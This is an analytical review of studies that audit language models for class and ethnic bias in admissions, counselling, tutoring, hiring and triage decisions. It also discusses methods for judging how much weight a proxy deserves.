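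Rewriting a résumé to make it sound more privileged changes its style as well as the cue, so a researcher could easily mistake one effect for the other. It is safer to change only a few words and to include control pairs in which an equally small but irrelevant detail changes. If swapping one ordinary hobby for another flips 6% of decisions, a 6% flip rate from swapping schools is no evidence that the school matters unless the flips mostly favor one school.

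That precaution can cause the test to miss some effects of family background. Applicants with professional parents probably get more help with their résumés, so polish, like exam marks, can pass on a family's advantages, and a test that changes only the name or the school won't detect this.

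## What matched-pair tests have found for names, schools, neighbourhoods and relatives

Researchers testing how language models respond to family background have found that some models favour poor applicants, some favour rich ones and some treat both alike. The cues used in these tests differ a great deal. A few give a family's income outright, while others only hint at it. Names mostly signal ethnic origin, so any effect of class is mixed with the effect of ethnicity.

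### Parents and household income

American college applications ask about family background fairly directly. Applicants say whether they qualify for a fee waiver, which depends mainly on household income, and whether they are first-generation students, usually meaning that neither parent has a degree. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, used both details to test four small open-weight models from 2024 (Gemma 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2 and Llama 3.1). They generated 30,000 applicant profiles in which marks, activities and background correlated roughly as they do among real applicants. Each model admitted or rejected applicants at 60 colleges, for a total of 4.8 million decisions. The profiles didn't include names or mention race, so the study isolates class better than most, although a ZIP code can hint at race.

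Nghiem and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each detail with the others held constant, because the profiles differed in too many ways at once for a strict matched-pair test. They report the effects as odds ratios, so a ratio of 2 means that the detail doubles the odds of admission. The first number in each table cell comes from models that answered only "admit" or "reject", and the second from models that also had to explain the decision.

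| Detail in the profile | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation student | 1.89 → 1.38 | 5.75 → 3.54 | 10.30 → 7.22 |
| Qualifies for a fee waiver | 2.25 → 3.67 | 2.04 → 1.70 | 1.86 → 2.10 |
| ZIP code one fifth higher by income | 1.06 → 1.12 | 1.04 → 1.01 | 1.07 → 1.05 |
| Public rather than private school | 0.95 → 0.72 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.84 |
| Record one fifth higher among applicants | 2.73 → 2.74 | 2.94 → 1.58 | 2.45 → 2.08 |

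For an applicant with an initial 20% chance of admission, a fee waiver raised the chance to between 32% and 36% when the models gave no explanation. First-generation status raised it to 32% with Gemma and 72% with Qwen. Qwen gave that status more weight than a rise of two fifths in the academic ranking. Llama rejected almost everyone, so there are no comparable figures for it.

Nghiem and colleagues report conflicting fee-waiver figures. Their text gives a range of 1.86 to 5.87, but the highest of the three ratios in their regression table is 2.25. When the instructions stated the college's exact acceptance rate, the ratio rose to 4.15 for Gemma and fell to 1.59 for Qwen.

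ZIP code and school type, which are indirect markers of hardship, had far smaller effects than direct statements of it. In decisions made without explanations, moving from the poorest fifth of ZIP codes to the richest raised the odds of admission by 17% to 31%, and attending a public school lowered them by 3% to 5%. The same models therefore slightly penalised applicants whose files only hinted at hardship, even though they favoured those whose files stated it.

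This is weak evidence that models ignore proxies. The instructions told them to use only what the profile stated and to infer nothing, and linking a five-digit ZIP code to a wealthy neighbourhood requires an inference. Models this small may also not know most ZIP codes. Each profile also stated whether the applicant qualified for a fee waiver, so the ZIP code added little information.

In Nghiem and colleagues' regressions, asking for an explanation did not consistently strengthen the preference for poorer applicants, although their abstract concludes that it did. The effect of first-generation status shrank in all three models, while the effect of the fee waiver grew in two and shrank in one. Explanations changed many individual verdicts. Except in Gemma, models tended to reverse rejections more often for poorer applicants and admissions more often for richer ones. Llama rejected nearly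 everyone until it was asked to explain its decisions, and then it also favoured first-generation applicants (3.38) and those with fee waivers (2.10).

GPT-4o-mini sorted 60,000 of the explanations by topic. First-generation status came up in 67% of them, the fee waiver in 44%, the type of school in 11% and the ZIP code in 5%, which roughly matches their influence on the decisions.

Colleges may well want some of this preference, since many consider hardship when they read an application. But most colleges in the sample that publish their criteria list first-generation status only as "considered", ranking it well below marks. Gemma's preference was also sometimes very large. When given a highly selective college's acceptance rate, it admitted 27% of the strongest applicants from the lowest fifth by SES, more than four times its rate for equally strong applicants from the highest fifth.

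A direct statement of class can also count against a student. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in the role of a school counsellor. Each case described "a student" or the same student with one of 14 labels, such as low-income, affluent or Hispanic male. The model picked one of four answers to a question about the student's prospects, behaviour or needs. Because each student had at most one label, the 243,000 answers can be used to measure the effect of class separately from race, though a model might still guess one from the other.

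When the models had little information beyond a class label, they rated low-income students 0.59 points below the unlabelled student in planning for life after graduation, and affluent students 0.39 points above, a gap of nearly a full point on a scale from 1 to 4. In college counselling, the differences were −0.42 and +0.47. Adding concrete facts, in this case average marks and attendance, reduced the typical effect of a class label from 0.31 points to 0.08.

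One of the questions behind the graduation ratings was whether the student was heading for service work or a professional career. Family wealth predicts this, so part of the gap may be a reasonable forecast from very little information. But a counsellor who acts on such a forecast may help make it come true, as employers who expect little of a group do in Arrow's account.

These results can't be compared directly with the admissions study on first-generation students, because Adamczyk and colleagues treat "first-generation" as an immigrant background, while a model could interpret it as being the first in the family to attend college. The models rated students with this label up to 0.42 points higher than the unlabelled student in questions about a meeting with parents.

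*SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used questions that described people by almost nothing except a class label. The researchers, who work for Enkrypt AI, a seller of AI security tools, asked 13 models 240 questions each, such as whether a working-class or an upper-class person should get a job meeting clients, judging only by first impressions of clothing. Two annotators decided whether each answer was biased. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one biased answer and Mistral Small gave 81. Questions about lifestyle drew biased answers 25% of the time and questions about urban and rural backgrounds 21%, compared with 2% for education.

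These rates mainly measure how willing a model is to answer a loaded question. They count a preference for either class, so they don't show which class a model favours, and a model that declines such a question may still react to class when it scores a file. The highest rate for any pair of classes, 19%, came from choices between upper-class and upper-middle-class people, perhaps because preferring one well-off person to another seems harmless. Kumar and colleagues add that occupations and neighbourhoods lead to biased answers without triggering refusals. This finding would matter more for real applications, but the templates they describe name the classes outright.

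None of these three studies gave a parent's occupation, named a relative at the employer or mentioned a legacy tie (a parent who attended the same college), so their results are a poor guide to how models treat such cues. A fee waiver suggests that an applicant has had to manage with less, and a model may rate the applicant higher for that. The same model would not necessarily rate an applicant lower for having a notary father, as in the Santiago file, which suggests comfort and connections.

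### Schools, languages of instruction and home areas

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, tested how language models judge the difficulty of explanation a student can handle. They described 100 Indian and 100 American students to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5-32B, which chose or wrote explanations of mathematics and science problems for each student. Every profile included income, type of college and home area. Indian profiles also included caste, exam board and language of schooling, and American profiles included race and type of school. None included the student's ability in the subject.

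All four models gave high-income students more complex explanations than low-income ones, with differences of 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations. For GPT-4o-mini, the smallest of these amounted to text at grade level 11.1 instead of 10.7, by formulas that estimate the years of schooling a reader needs. The proxies had smaller effects:

- **Type of college.** Students at elite institutions mostly received explanations 0.17 to 0.38 standard deviations more complex than students at less prestigious ones.
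- **Language of instruction.** Three models gave students schooled in English more complex text than those schooled in Hindi or a regional language, by 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations. GPT-4o showed no reliable difference, and the effect appeared mainly on one of the two sets of problems.
- **Home area.** City students received more complex text than rural ones, by up to 0.32 standard deviations, with smaller gaps among the American profiles.

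Caste, race and type of school had no reliable effect in most conditions. Gupta and colleagues say in their introduction that language of instruction had the largest effect in India, but their results show a larger effect for income.

A more complex explanation is not always better. In one example, Qwen explained an electrical circuit problem at grade level 18.7 to a rich student at one of India's elite institutes of technology, and at level 8.4 to a poor, disabled, rural student from a Scheduled Tribe. Both explanations find the voltage across a capacitor by subtracting 100 volts from 200, which is wrong for alternating current. But the simpler explanation reached its length limit while still covering basic concepts, so the poorer student didn't get the later steps.

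The cues also differ in how well they justify a simpler answer. A student taught in Hindi may find simpler English easier to follow, but it is harder to see why a low income alone should call for simpler physics.

Gupta and colleagues report that disadvantages compound, with a gap of 2.55 grade levels between the most and least privileged profiles. As support, they show that explanations varied more as they added gender, income and caste to the profile, but the variation would also grow if each disadvantage only added its own effect. The gap of 1.15 grade levels between rich students at elite institutes and poor students at state colleges is better evidence, because it looks larger than the sum of the separate effects of income and college. With only 100 profiles per country, few students have any given combination of traits, so the size of the extra effect is uncertain.

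*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Iso and colleagues of how models match résumés to jobs. In that audit, recent models showed less gender and racial bias than older ones, but biases linked to educational background remained significant. Some of the weight given to educational background may be justified, as with the expensive school in Santiago.

Neither the admissions study nor the tutoring study used street addresses or tested decisions about jobs, loans or tenancies. A weak effect of ZIP codes on college admissions is little evidence of their effect on lending, where a ZIP code may also predict default.

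### Everyday details and anonymised résumés

A child's homework can reveal household income without mentioning it. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a paper presented in April 2026, describes an experiment with two mathematics worksheets with the same sums and mistakes. One mentioned Whole Foods (an expensive grocer), a Tesla and violin recitals. The other mentioned Dollar General (a discount chain), a pickup truck and quinceañeras (the parties many Latin American families hold for a girl's fifteenth birthday).

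Eight older models marked each worksheet 30 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the richer version about 10 percentage points more, and GPT-4 Turbo gave it about 2 more. Five models gave both versions full marks despite the mistakes, so their marks could not reveal a preference. The difference for GPT-4o-mini was small enough that it could be due to chance.

A single pair of worksheets is weak evidence, however often a model marks it, and quinceañeras signal ethnicity as well as class. In the printed example, one answer also reads $23.03 and the other $23.0. If that slip was in the text given to the models, it alone could have lowered the marks for the version suggesting a poorer family.

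Employers who remove names from résumés to prevent discrimination usually leave in similar details, such as the applicant's languages, clubs, voluntary work and hobbies. Tan and colleagues tested what these details reveal in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements, then made 40 versions of each by adding a short section of such details. Five versions were typical of each of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. They gave the 4,000 versions and the 100 originals to 18 models.

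Tan and colleagues found that the models identified the intended groups almost perfectly, with F1 scores from 0.93 to nearly 1 for ethnicity and from 0.91 to 0.98 for gender. Missed group members and wrong guesses both lower the F1 score, which equals 1 when there are neither. The researchers had picked stereotypical details, such as mosque volunteering for Malay applicants and temple food distribution for Indian ones, so the high scores are unsurprising.

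Tan and colleagues then removed the details one category at a time, always removing languages last. Gemini 3 Flash's score for ethnicity stayed near 0.97 until they removed the languages, when it fell to 0.13. Languages are therefore enough to reveal ethnicity, but the test could not show whether clubs and hobbies would have been enough too.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether nine open-weight models could identify a candidate's background from résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. They wrote 20 base résumés and 31 versions of each, for a total of 620. Every version listed English as the only language, while the rest of the prose suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, plainly in some versions and very faintly in others. The models could name a background or answer that it couldn't be determined.

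On average, the models named the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right about the most obvious cues, but their accuracy on the subtlest ranged from 9% to 69%. An employer who deletes an applicant's name and list of languages can therefore still leave their ethnic origin detectable. Tests that use only obvious cues would also miss the differences between models, because every model gets those cues right.

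The two studies had different results on whether the models also treated the groups differently. In the Singapore study, the models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking for a reason before the verdict did not reliably reduce the disparities, and it enlarged them for some models. In the Sydney study, Chen and Xiao found that any common effect of a minority background on suitability scores was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. Most models also shortlisted everyone, so their shortlisting decisions could not differ between groups.

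Part of the disagreement may come from the measure Tan and colleagues used, which records, for each job, whether any résumé from a group reached the highest score given for that job. A group that always misses the top score by one point gets the same rate as a group that always misses by 20, so small differences in scores can produce large disparities in the top-score rate. When Chen and Xiao calculated the same rate, their estimates were very uncertain and the order of the groups changed from model to model.

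A larger artefact appeared when Chen and Xiao had models compare résumés in pairs. When they forbade ties, the selection rate for minority backgrounds was 0.39 times the Anglo rate. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so an auditor might have reported severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the disparity disappeared. When forced to choose, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. They also chose résumés with an additional section more often than those without one, and résumés with an ethnically neutral section did best.

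Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, which may go slightly too far. An employer with one vacancy has to break ties, and a model that kept breaking them against the same group would harm that group. But a forced choice can make a model with only a slight preference pick the same group every time, so it doesn't show how strong the preference is. Forced choices can't explain the Singapore results, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties.

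Neither study tested whether models could detect class, though they probably can when the clues are plain enough. Rivera and Tilcsik signalled class to law firms by mentioning sailing and polo, and this kind of anonymisation would remove neither.

### Names, averages and individual applicants

Names are the most common cue in this research and among the least direct evidence of family background. The largest recent test, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), used 2,484 anonymised résumés, each in 12 versions for men and women from six groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white). Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

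Every model gave higher average estimates to men in both roles, by about 1% to 3%. Ethnic differences depended much more on the model. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters, 19 of the 30 comparisons between ethnic groups of the same gender showed significant differences for GPT-3.5, 17 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for DeepSeek, 5 for Mistral and none for Llama. Asian versions tended to rank highest, and white and Native American versions lowest.

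This ranking is hard to interpret because the versions differed in more than the name. Each also signalled the group with a line about affiliations, and sometimes a language. In a separate check, four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time and the white ones 8%. These last two groups, which the models most often failed to identify, were also the two ranked lowest. Keita and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may partly reflect how clearly a version signalled any minority background.

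They examined a similar problem with gender more closely. Men's versions had more assertive descriptions, while women's had warmer ones. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, they varied these descriptions separately from the line with the name, title and pronouns. Where that line had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions for the rest. They did not run this experiment for ethnicity, and the study does not separate class from ethnic origin.

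Tests that change only the name, such as those by Vohra and Ravikiran and Abdullah X, have often found less.

An average change near zero can still include large changes for individual applicants. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the admissions study, looked for such changes when a model summarises a résumé for someone else to judge. In *Bias in the Tails*, they had four models write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 synthetic résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names, signalling men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. The first three sentences of each summary reported the applicant's experience, and the fourth assessed how well it suited the job.

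The factual sentences changed little with the name, and the average tone barely changed, but the assessment occasionally shifted substantially. In assessing one candidate for a chief executive's post, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" when the candidate had an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" when the candidate had a Black man's name. The wording used with the Asian woman's name describes managing staff as something the candidate could do rather than something the candidate does.

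To see whether such differences mattered, Nghiem and colleagues had Gemma and GPT-4o-mini score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The summaries almost never contained the applicant's name. The table shows how often the scores for one applicant's eight versions differed by at least two points when Gemma wrote the summaries.

| What the judging model saw | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
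|---|---|---|
| The résumé with the name | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the sentence of assessment | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| The whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

When the judges saw the résumé, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the assessment, its scores showed no significant difference between groups, even though individual scores moved more. An auditor who compared only group averages would have called the assessment-only system fairer. With a cutoff of 6, two names picked at random for the same applicant led to different decisions 8.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 10.2% with Gemma.

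Most of this instability probably has little to do with names. Nghiem and colleagues ran every summary twice. Among the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large shift in the assessment, 72% to 88% also showed a large shift when the name stayed the same. For some combinations of résumé and job, almost any disturbance changes the wording. An applicant who loses an interview this way has a reason to complain, but mostly that the decision was arbitrary. The finding also suggests a simple precaution of running each file twice under the same name and sending the unstable ones to a person.

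### Why the direction differs between studies

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from what researchers ask models. An admissions decision is about who should get a place, and a model may treat hardship as a reason to admit someone. A question about a student's future career or a suitable salary is closer to a forecast. A model that has learned about real inequalities will predict worse outcomes for poorer people, even if it would choose the poorer of two applicants for a place.

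There is some evidence within single studies that the same models respond differently to a label depending on the task and the details of the case. Keita and colleagues found a gender gap in every model's salary estimates but only a small gender difference in the job titles the same models recommended. In the counselling study, models rated Black girls above the unlabelled student for college counselling when the case included little other information, but rated Hispanic boys below that student for gifted programmes. When a case vaguely described a student as disengaged, almost any label raised the rating, as if the student's background excused the disengagement.

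It also matters whether a file states disadvantage or only hints at it. Developers train models to be careful with disadvantaged groups, and a fee waiver or the word "low-income" is an obvious sign of disadvantage, while a public school or a modest address may not be. This could explain why the admissions models favoured applicants with fee waivers but leaned slightly towards private schools and richer ZIP codes. If so, a model could favour poorer applicants in a test that states poverty outright, yet prefer wealthier ones in ordinary files, which contain many more hints than statements.

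Effects are larger when files contain little detail. Adamczyk and colleagues found an average effect of 0.19 points across all their labels when descriptions were vague, and 0.07 when descriptions included concrete measures such as marks and attendance. Most real applications include that kind of detail, so the largest gaps in the counselling study reflect a situation that admissions officers and employers seldom meet.

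Mixing class with ethnicity can also change the apparent direction of a bias, because a model may react to the two in opposite ways. Gupta and colleagues avoided some of this problem by stating race and income separately in the same American profile. The explanations changed with income but mostly not with race. If they had used only names, any reaction to presumed poverty would have looked like a reaction to race.

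## Tests in which the right weight for a proxy is known

A matched-pair test can show that a cue changed a decision, but not whether the change was a mistake. The admissions models that favoured first-generation students may have given that detail too much weight or about the right weight, and an odds ratio is consistent with both. Economists who study human employers have the same difficulty. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) points out that an employer who treats two groups differently may hold accurate beliefs about them, hold inaccurate beliefs, or dislike one of the groups. Its review of economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 found that fewer than 7% considered inaccurate beliefs.

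Audits of language models often have the same gap. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports how often models changed a patient's urgency rating when a proxy was added to the case. The rate was 5% for a specially trained version of Qwen2.5-7B and 41% for MedGemma-27B, a model built for medicine. If some of the added details bear on how ill the patient is, a model that ignores them is also making mistakes, so the lower rate alone doesn't show that the Qwen model is fairer. To compare the two models, we need to know how far the ratings should have moved.

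Wu and Xiao invent the patients and write the rule that determines their outcomes. They therefore know exactly what each detail predicts and can calculate the right response to it.

### How the audit works

Each simulated patient belongs to one of two groups, but the model's input doesn't include the group. In most of the comparisons, a list of twelve numbers describes each patient. Eight are task fields, such as "creatinine marker", which always contribute to the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, whose values tend to be higher in one group than the other. Wu and Xiao set the proxies' contribution to true risk, which ranges from nothing to about a third of its variance. The group has no direct effect on risk.

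The model reads about two patients and chooses which one to treat first. In the main version of the test, the model is also given a list of eighty other patients with their risk scores and is asked to work out the pattern. Wu and Xiao used 99 pairs of patients, ranging from near ties to clear differences, and showed each pair in both orders.

They then rewrote one patient in each pair, whom they call the target. One version of the target has the proxy values that this patient would have as a member of the first group, and the other has the values for the second. The target's task fields and the other patient stay the same. The proxy-specific effect (PSE) is the difference this makes to how often the model picks the target:

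PSE = (1/n) Σₚ [ (Zₚ₁₀ + Zₚ₁₁)/2 − (Zₚ₀₀ + Zₚ₀₁)/2 ]

Z is 1 when the model picks the target and 0 when it doesn't. Its three subscripts give the pair, the group whose proxy values the target has, and the order of the two patients. Suppose the model picks a target in both orders with one set of proxy values, but in only one order with the other. That pair contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If 40 of the 99 pairs contributed 0.5 and the rest contributed 0, the effect would be 20/99, or about 20 percentage points. Wu and Xiao call this number the model's reliance on the proxies.

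They compare it with two references. The first is the true rule, which always picks the patient with the higher true risk. When the proxies add nothing to risk, swapping them never changes that choice, so the reference value is exactly zero.

Nobody could recover the true rule perfectly from eighty noisy examples, however, so the second reference is a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same eighty. It assumes that risk is a weighted sum of the fields plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that before seeing any data each weight is probably within a unit or two of zero. Its best estimate of the weights is

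θ̂ = (XᵀX + 0.25·I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the examples' fields, y their risk scores, and I is the identity matrix. The 0.25 is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, and it pulls the estimates slightly towards zero. The regression then faces the same swaps as the model. Wu and Xiao report excess when the 95% interval for the model's reliance minus the reference lies entirely above zero, and a shortfall when it lies entirely below.

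The regression has an advantage because it is given the linear form of the rule and the noise level of the scores. Wu and Xiao describe it as one specific learner, not the only possible standard.

### Reliance that hardly follows the evidence

The table shows reliance in percentage points as Wu and Xiao made the proxies more predictive. The proxies had neutral medical names, and every prompt included the eighty examples.

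| | Proxies predict nothing | Weakly predictive | Moderately predictive | Strongly predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0 | 6 | 17 | 27 |
| Regression on the same examples | 0 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 21 | 26 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

When the proxies predicted nothing, swapping them still moved the models' choices by 21 to 29 points, while the regression's average reliance was zero. As the proxies became useful, the regression's reliance rose by 23 points and the models' barely changed. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the regression's was 0, and 21 when the regression's was 23. An ordinary matched-pair test would show nearly the same effect in both cases, although DeepSeek's reliance was almost all error in the first and about right in the second.

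Wu and Xiao summarise this with a tracking slope, calculated by regressing a model's reliance against the reference learner's. A slope of 1 means the model adjusts as much as the reference learner does, and 0 means it doesn't adjust at all. The slope was 0.05 pooled over Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers vary from run to run, and when Wu and Xiao measured its slope again with two runs per prompt, they got 0.28.

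The pairs of patients were the same in every column, so a model could learn only from the eighty examples that the proxies had become useful. The models seem to have learned little of any kind from these examples. With twelve fields and useless proxies, DeepSeek ranked 34% of pairs wrongly both with and without the examples, while the regression got 2% wrong and guessing would get 50% wrong. The flat response may therefore reflect a general weakness at finding patterns in rows of numbers, rather than a specific tendency to rely on proxies. GPT-5.6 Terra's results with only six fields also suggest this, since it ranked just 9% of pairs wrongly and its reliance on useless proxies was 7 points.

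Two checks on Sonnet also limit how far these figures generalize. When the prompt stated the weight of each field, Sonnet applied those weights, and swapping proxies had exactly zero effect. When Wu and Xiao drew pairs at random, without deliberately including close ones, the task fields alone were enough to decide most comparisons. A reliance of 20 points therefore applies to a set of cases with many close calls, and it would probably be lower across ordinary files.

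### Ordered labels and field names

A model might use a useless proxy because it takes a higher number to mean a sicker patient. Wu and Xiao tested this by dividing each useless proxy into four bands and labeling the bands in two ways, as level 1 to level 4 or as arbitrary two-letter codes. Both sets of labels carry the same information, and the regression treats them identically.

Three of the four models relied more on ordered levels than on meaningless codes. Sonnet's reliance was 8.6 points with levels and −1.5 with codes, Qwen's was 26.8 and 10.1, and GPT's was 7.3 and 2.0. DeepSeek's results differed in the same direction, but the difference could be chance. Order is only part of the explanation, since Qwen also relied on the codes.

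A model with this habit can treat two groups differently without inferring anything about group membership, as long as the values on some scale run higher in one group. Many fields that track family background are scales of this kind, including income bands and area deprivation scores, and Wu and Xiao recommend that auditors start with them. A simple check is to replace the ordered values with arbitrary labels and see whether the model relies on the field less. Their result might also help explain why ZIP codes had so little effect in the admissions study by Nghiem and colleagues, since a ZIP code is an arbitrary label. Listing "neighbourhood income: level 2 of 10" in the same file could produce a larger effect.

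The names of the fields mattered too. Wu and Xiao kept the numbers but replaced names like "inflammation composite" with social ones such as "community health index" and "occupation exposure score". In prompts without examples, this reduced reliance on useless proxies by about 21 points for Sonnet, about 15 for GPT, 9 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek. The new names eliminated Sonnet's excess reliance, but Sonnet also ignored the socially named fields when they did predict risk, and so fell 10 to 12 points short of the true rule.

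Part of the drop comes from the wording, because a high community health index sounds good, but the prompt said that higher values meant greater severity. The rest may be caution that the models learned in training. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that a model should sometimes distinguish between groups, as American law does by drafting only men, and they found that existing methods for reducing bias may make models worse at this. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often identify the relevant difference but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Asking models to identify relevant differences before deciding improved their answers on four benchmarks. A similar default to equal treatment could explain Sonnet's shortfall, but Wu and Xiao's design can't separate the effect of caution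 from the effect of the wording.

The restraint mostly disappeared when the prompt included eighty examples. Sonnet's reliance on useless proxies with social names rose from −1.0 to 18.6 points, and GPT's rose from 7.6 to 26.3. Sonnet's was still 15.7 when Wu and Xiao built the examples so that no proxy had any linear correlation with risk. The examples were not the only difference between the prompts, since only the prompt without them included the statement that higher values are worse. Even so, the result should worry an employer who tests a model on applicants' files alone and then deploys it with a batch of scored past applicants in the prompt.

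### A test on hospital records

Wu and Xiao also ran a version with real American hospital records of patients with diabetes from 1999 to 2008. Sonnet chose which of two discharged patients should get a follow-up call first. For the outcome rule, Wu and Xiao regressed readmission within thirty days on nine clinical fields, and the rule predicted readmission only weakly. It did not include the proxies, which were the patient's insurer and route of admission. Race was the hidden attribute, used only to work out which insurer and route a similar patient of the other race would probably have had.

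Over 1,200 pairs, the swap changed Sonnet's choices by 0.2 points and the regression's by 1.3, so there was no sign that Sonnet gave the proxy too much weight. The test was weak, however, because only 379 of the 1,200 targets got a different insurer or route, and only 42 moved into or out of the category for Medicaid and self-paying patients.

In a second experiment with a much stronger contrast, Wu and Xiao changed the target's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a large private insurer, to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. They also rewrote the outcome rule so that this category did predict risk. Under the new rule, the change should have made the target 10.4 points more likely to get the first call, but Sonnet's choices moved by 40.3 points.

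The insurer result is the closest the study comes to testing socio-economic status, and the excess favoured the poorer patient. It also complicates the explanation based on ordered labels, because insurers' names have no order, yet changing the name produced an excess of about 30 points. A model can therefore over-rely on a field shown without an order, at least when the model already has associations with the categories.

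### Why accuracy did not reveal the errors

The models' accuracy in ranking patients was a poor guide to whether they misused a field. With social names, no examples and useless proxies, all four models ranked 30% to 32% of pairs wrongly, but their reliance on the proxies ranged from −1 to 16 points. A model that ranked every pair correctly could not make large errors of this kind, but these models were far from that level of accuracy.

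Accuracy can improve even while the misuse continues. Qwen's accuracy rose by about 15 points as the proxies became more predictive, mostly because the outcomes changed to match choices it was already making. Wu and Xiao took the choices Qwen had made when the proxies were useless and scored them against the outcomes in the version with strong proxies. That alone produced 12 of the 15 points.

Accuracy and reliance are related to some extent. Within a given condition, Sonnet was somewhat more likely to respond to the swap on pairs it ranked wrongly. But an employer who knows only that a model picks good candidates 70% of the time can't tell how much weight it gives to the candidates' schools.

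### Finding a reference for family background

Wu and Xiao did not test surnames, schools or parents' jobs. The hidden group in their simulation has no social meaning, and Medicaid coverage reflects a patient's current income more than the family the patient was born into. A sign of hardship can also be a reason to see a patient first in triage, whereas it may make an employer doubt an applicant. Finally, most application files are prose, which models may handle better than columns of decimals.

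The method should carry over more easily than the numbers. An auditor could invent applicants, set how well attending an expensive school predicts their job performance, show the model some scored examples, and then change an applicant's school. This would show whether the model follows the evidence it has, but not how much weight a real school deserves, which depends on real outcomes.

*Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) provides the sort of data an auditor would need, using first-year grades at several of the most selective American colleges. Students with top test scores averaged 0.43 grade points higher, on a 4-point scale, than students of similar background who scored 1200 on the SAT. Students from less advantaged high schools earned about the same grades as others with the same scores, and there was no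 sign that the tests had underrated first-generation or low-income students. A forecast of first-year grades at such colleges should therefore give little or no extra credit for an applicant's background once the test score is known. The admissions models' preference for first-generation students would need some other justification.

By contrast, Times Higher Education's *Study finds more evidence of state school ‘advantage’ in degrees* describes English research in which students from state schools were more likely to become high achievers than students from private schools who had entered university with the same grades. On that evidence, a private school should count slightly against an applicant whose grades are already in the file. The correct weight for a school depends on the country, the outcome, and what else the reader knows.

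### When the outcomes are biased

Real outcomes are harder to use as a benchmark than simulated ones. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) sets out two conditions for using them: an objective measure of the outcome, and a sample unaffected by past biased decisions. Employers rarely meet either condition, because they know how well people performed only if they hired them, and their measure of performance is often a manager's opinion. Even Friedman and colleagues could observe only students who had enrolled, and a college that admits someone with a low test score has usually seen other strengths.

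Suppose 60% of a firm's recruits do the job well, whether they come from rich or poor families, but managers give good ratings to 60% of the rich recruits and only 48% of the poor ones. A regression fitted to those ratings would predict good ratings 12 percentage points more often for rich recruits. An audit that used this regression as its benchmark would find no excess in a model that copied the 12-point advantage, although the whole advantage is excess when measured against actual performance.

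*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a similar case, a program widely used in American health care that selected patients for extra help by predicting their medical costs. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked the program's weights against costs would have found them about right.

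For class, the clearest evidence comes from academic careers. Stansbury and Rodriguez (2026), in *The Class Gap in Career Progression*, compared people with doctorates in the same field from the same university, holding race, gender and country of birth constant. Among those who became tenured professors, first-generation graduates were 10% less likely to work at a research-intensive university than classmates with a parent who had a graduate degree other than a PhD. Detailed measures of research output explained less than a fifth of the class gap in getting tenure. An auditor who treated tenure as proof of merit would therefore get a reference weight that penalizes first-generation candidates, and differences in research output would justify only a small part of that penalty. Stansbury and Rodriguez think that professional connections and familiarity with unwritten rules play a large part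 in the rest of the gap, which isn't necessarily due to prejudice by tenure committees.

A biased outcome measure can reverse the sign of the right weight. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, use the example of predicting crime from arrests. Police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods than in others. If two people have the same criminal record, the one from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. A forecast of arrests should therefore count that neighbourhood against a person, while a forecast of behaviour should count it in their favour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that leaving the neighbourhood out is better in such cases.

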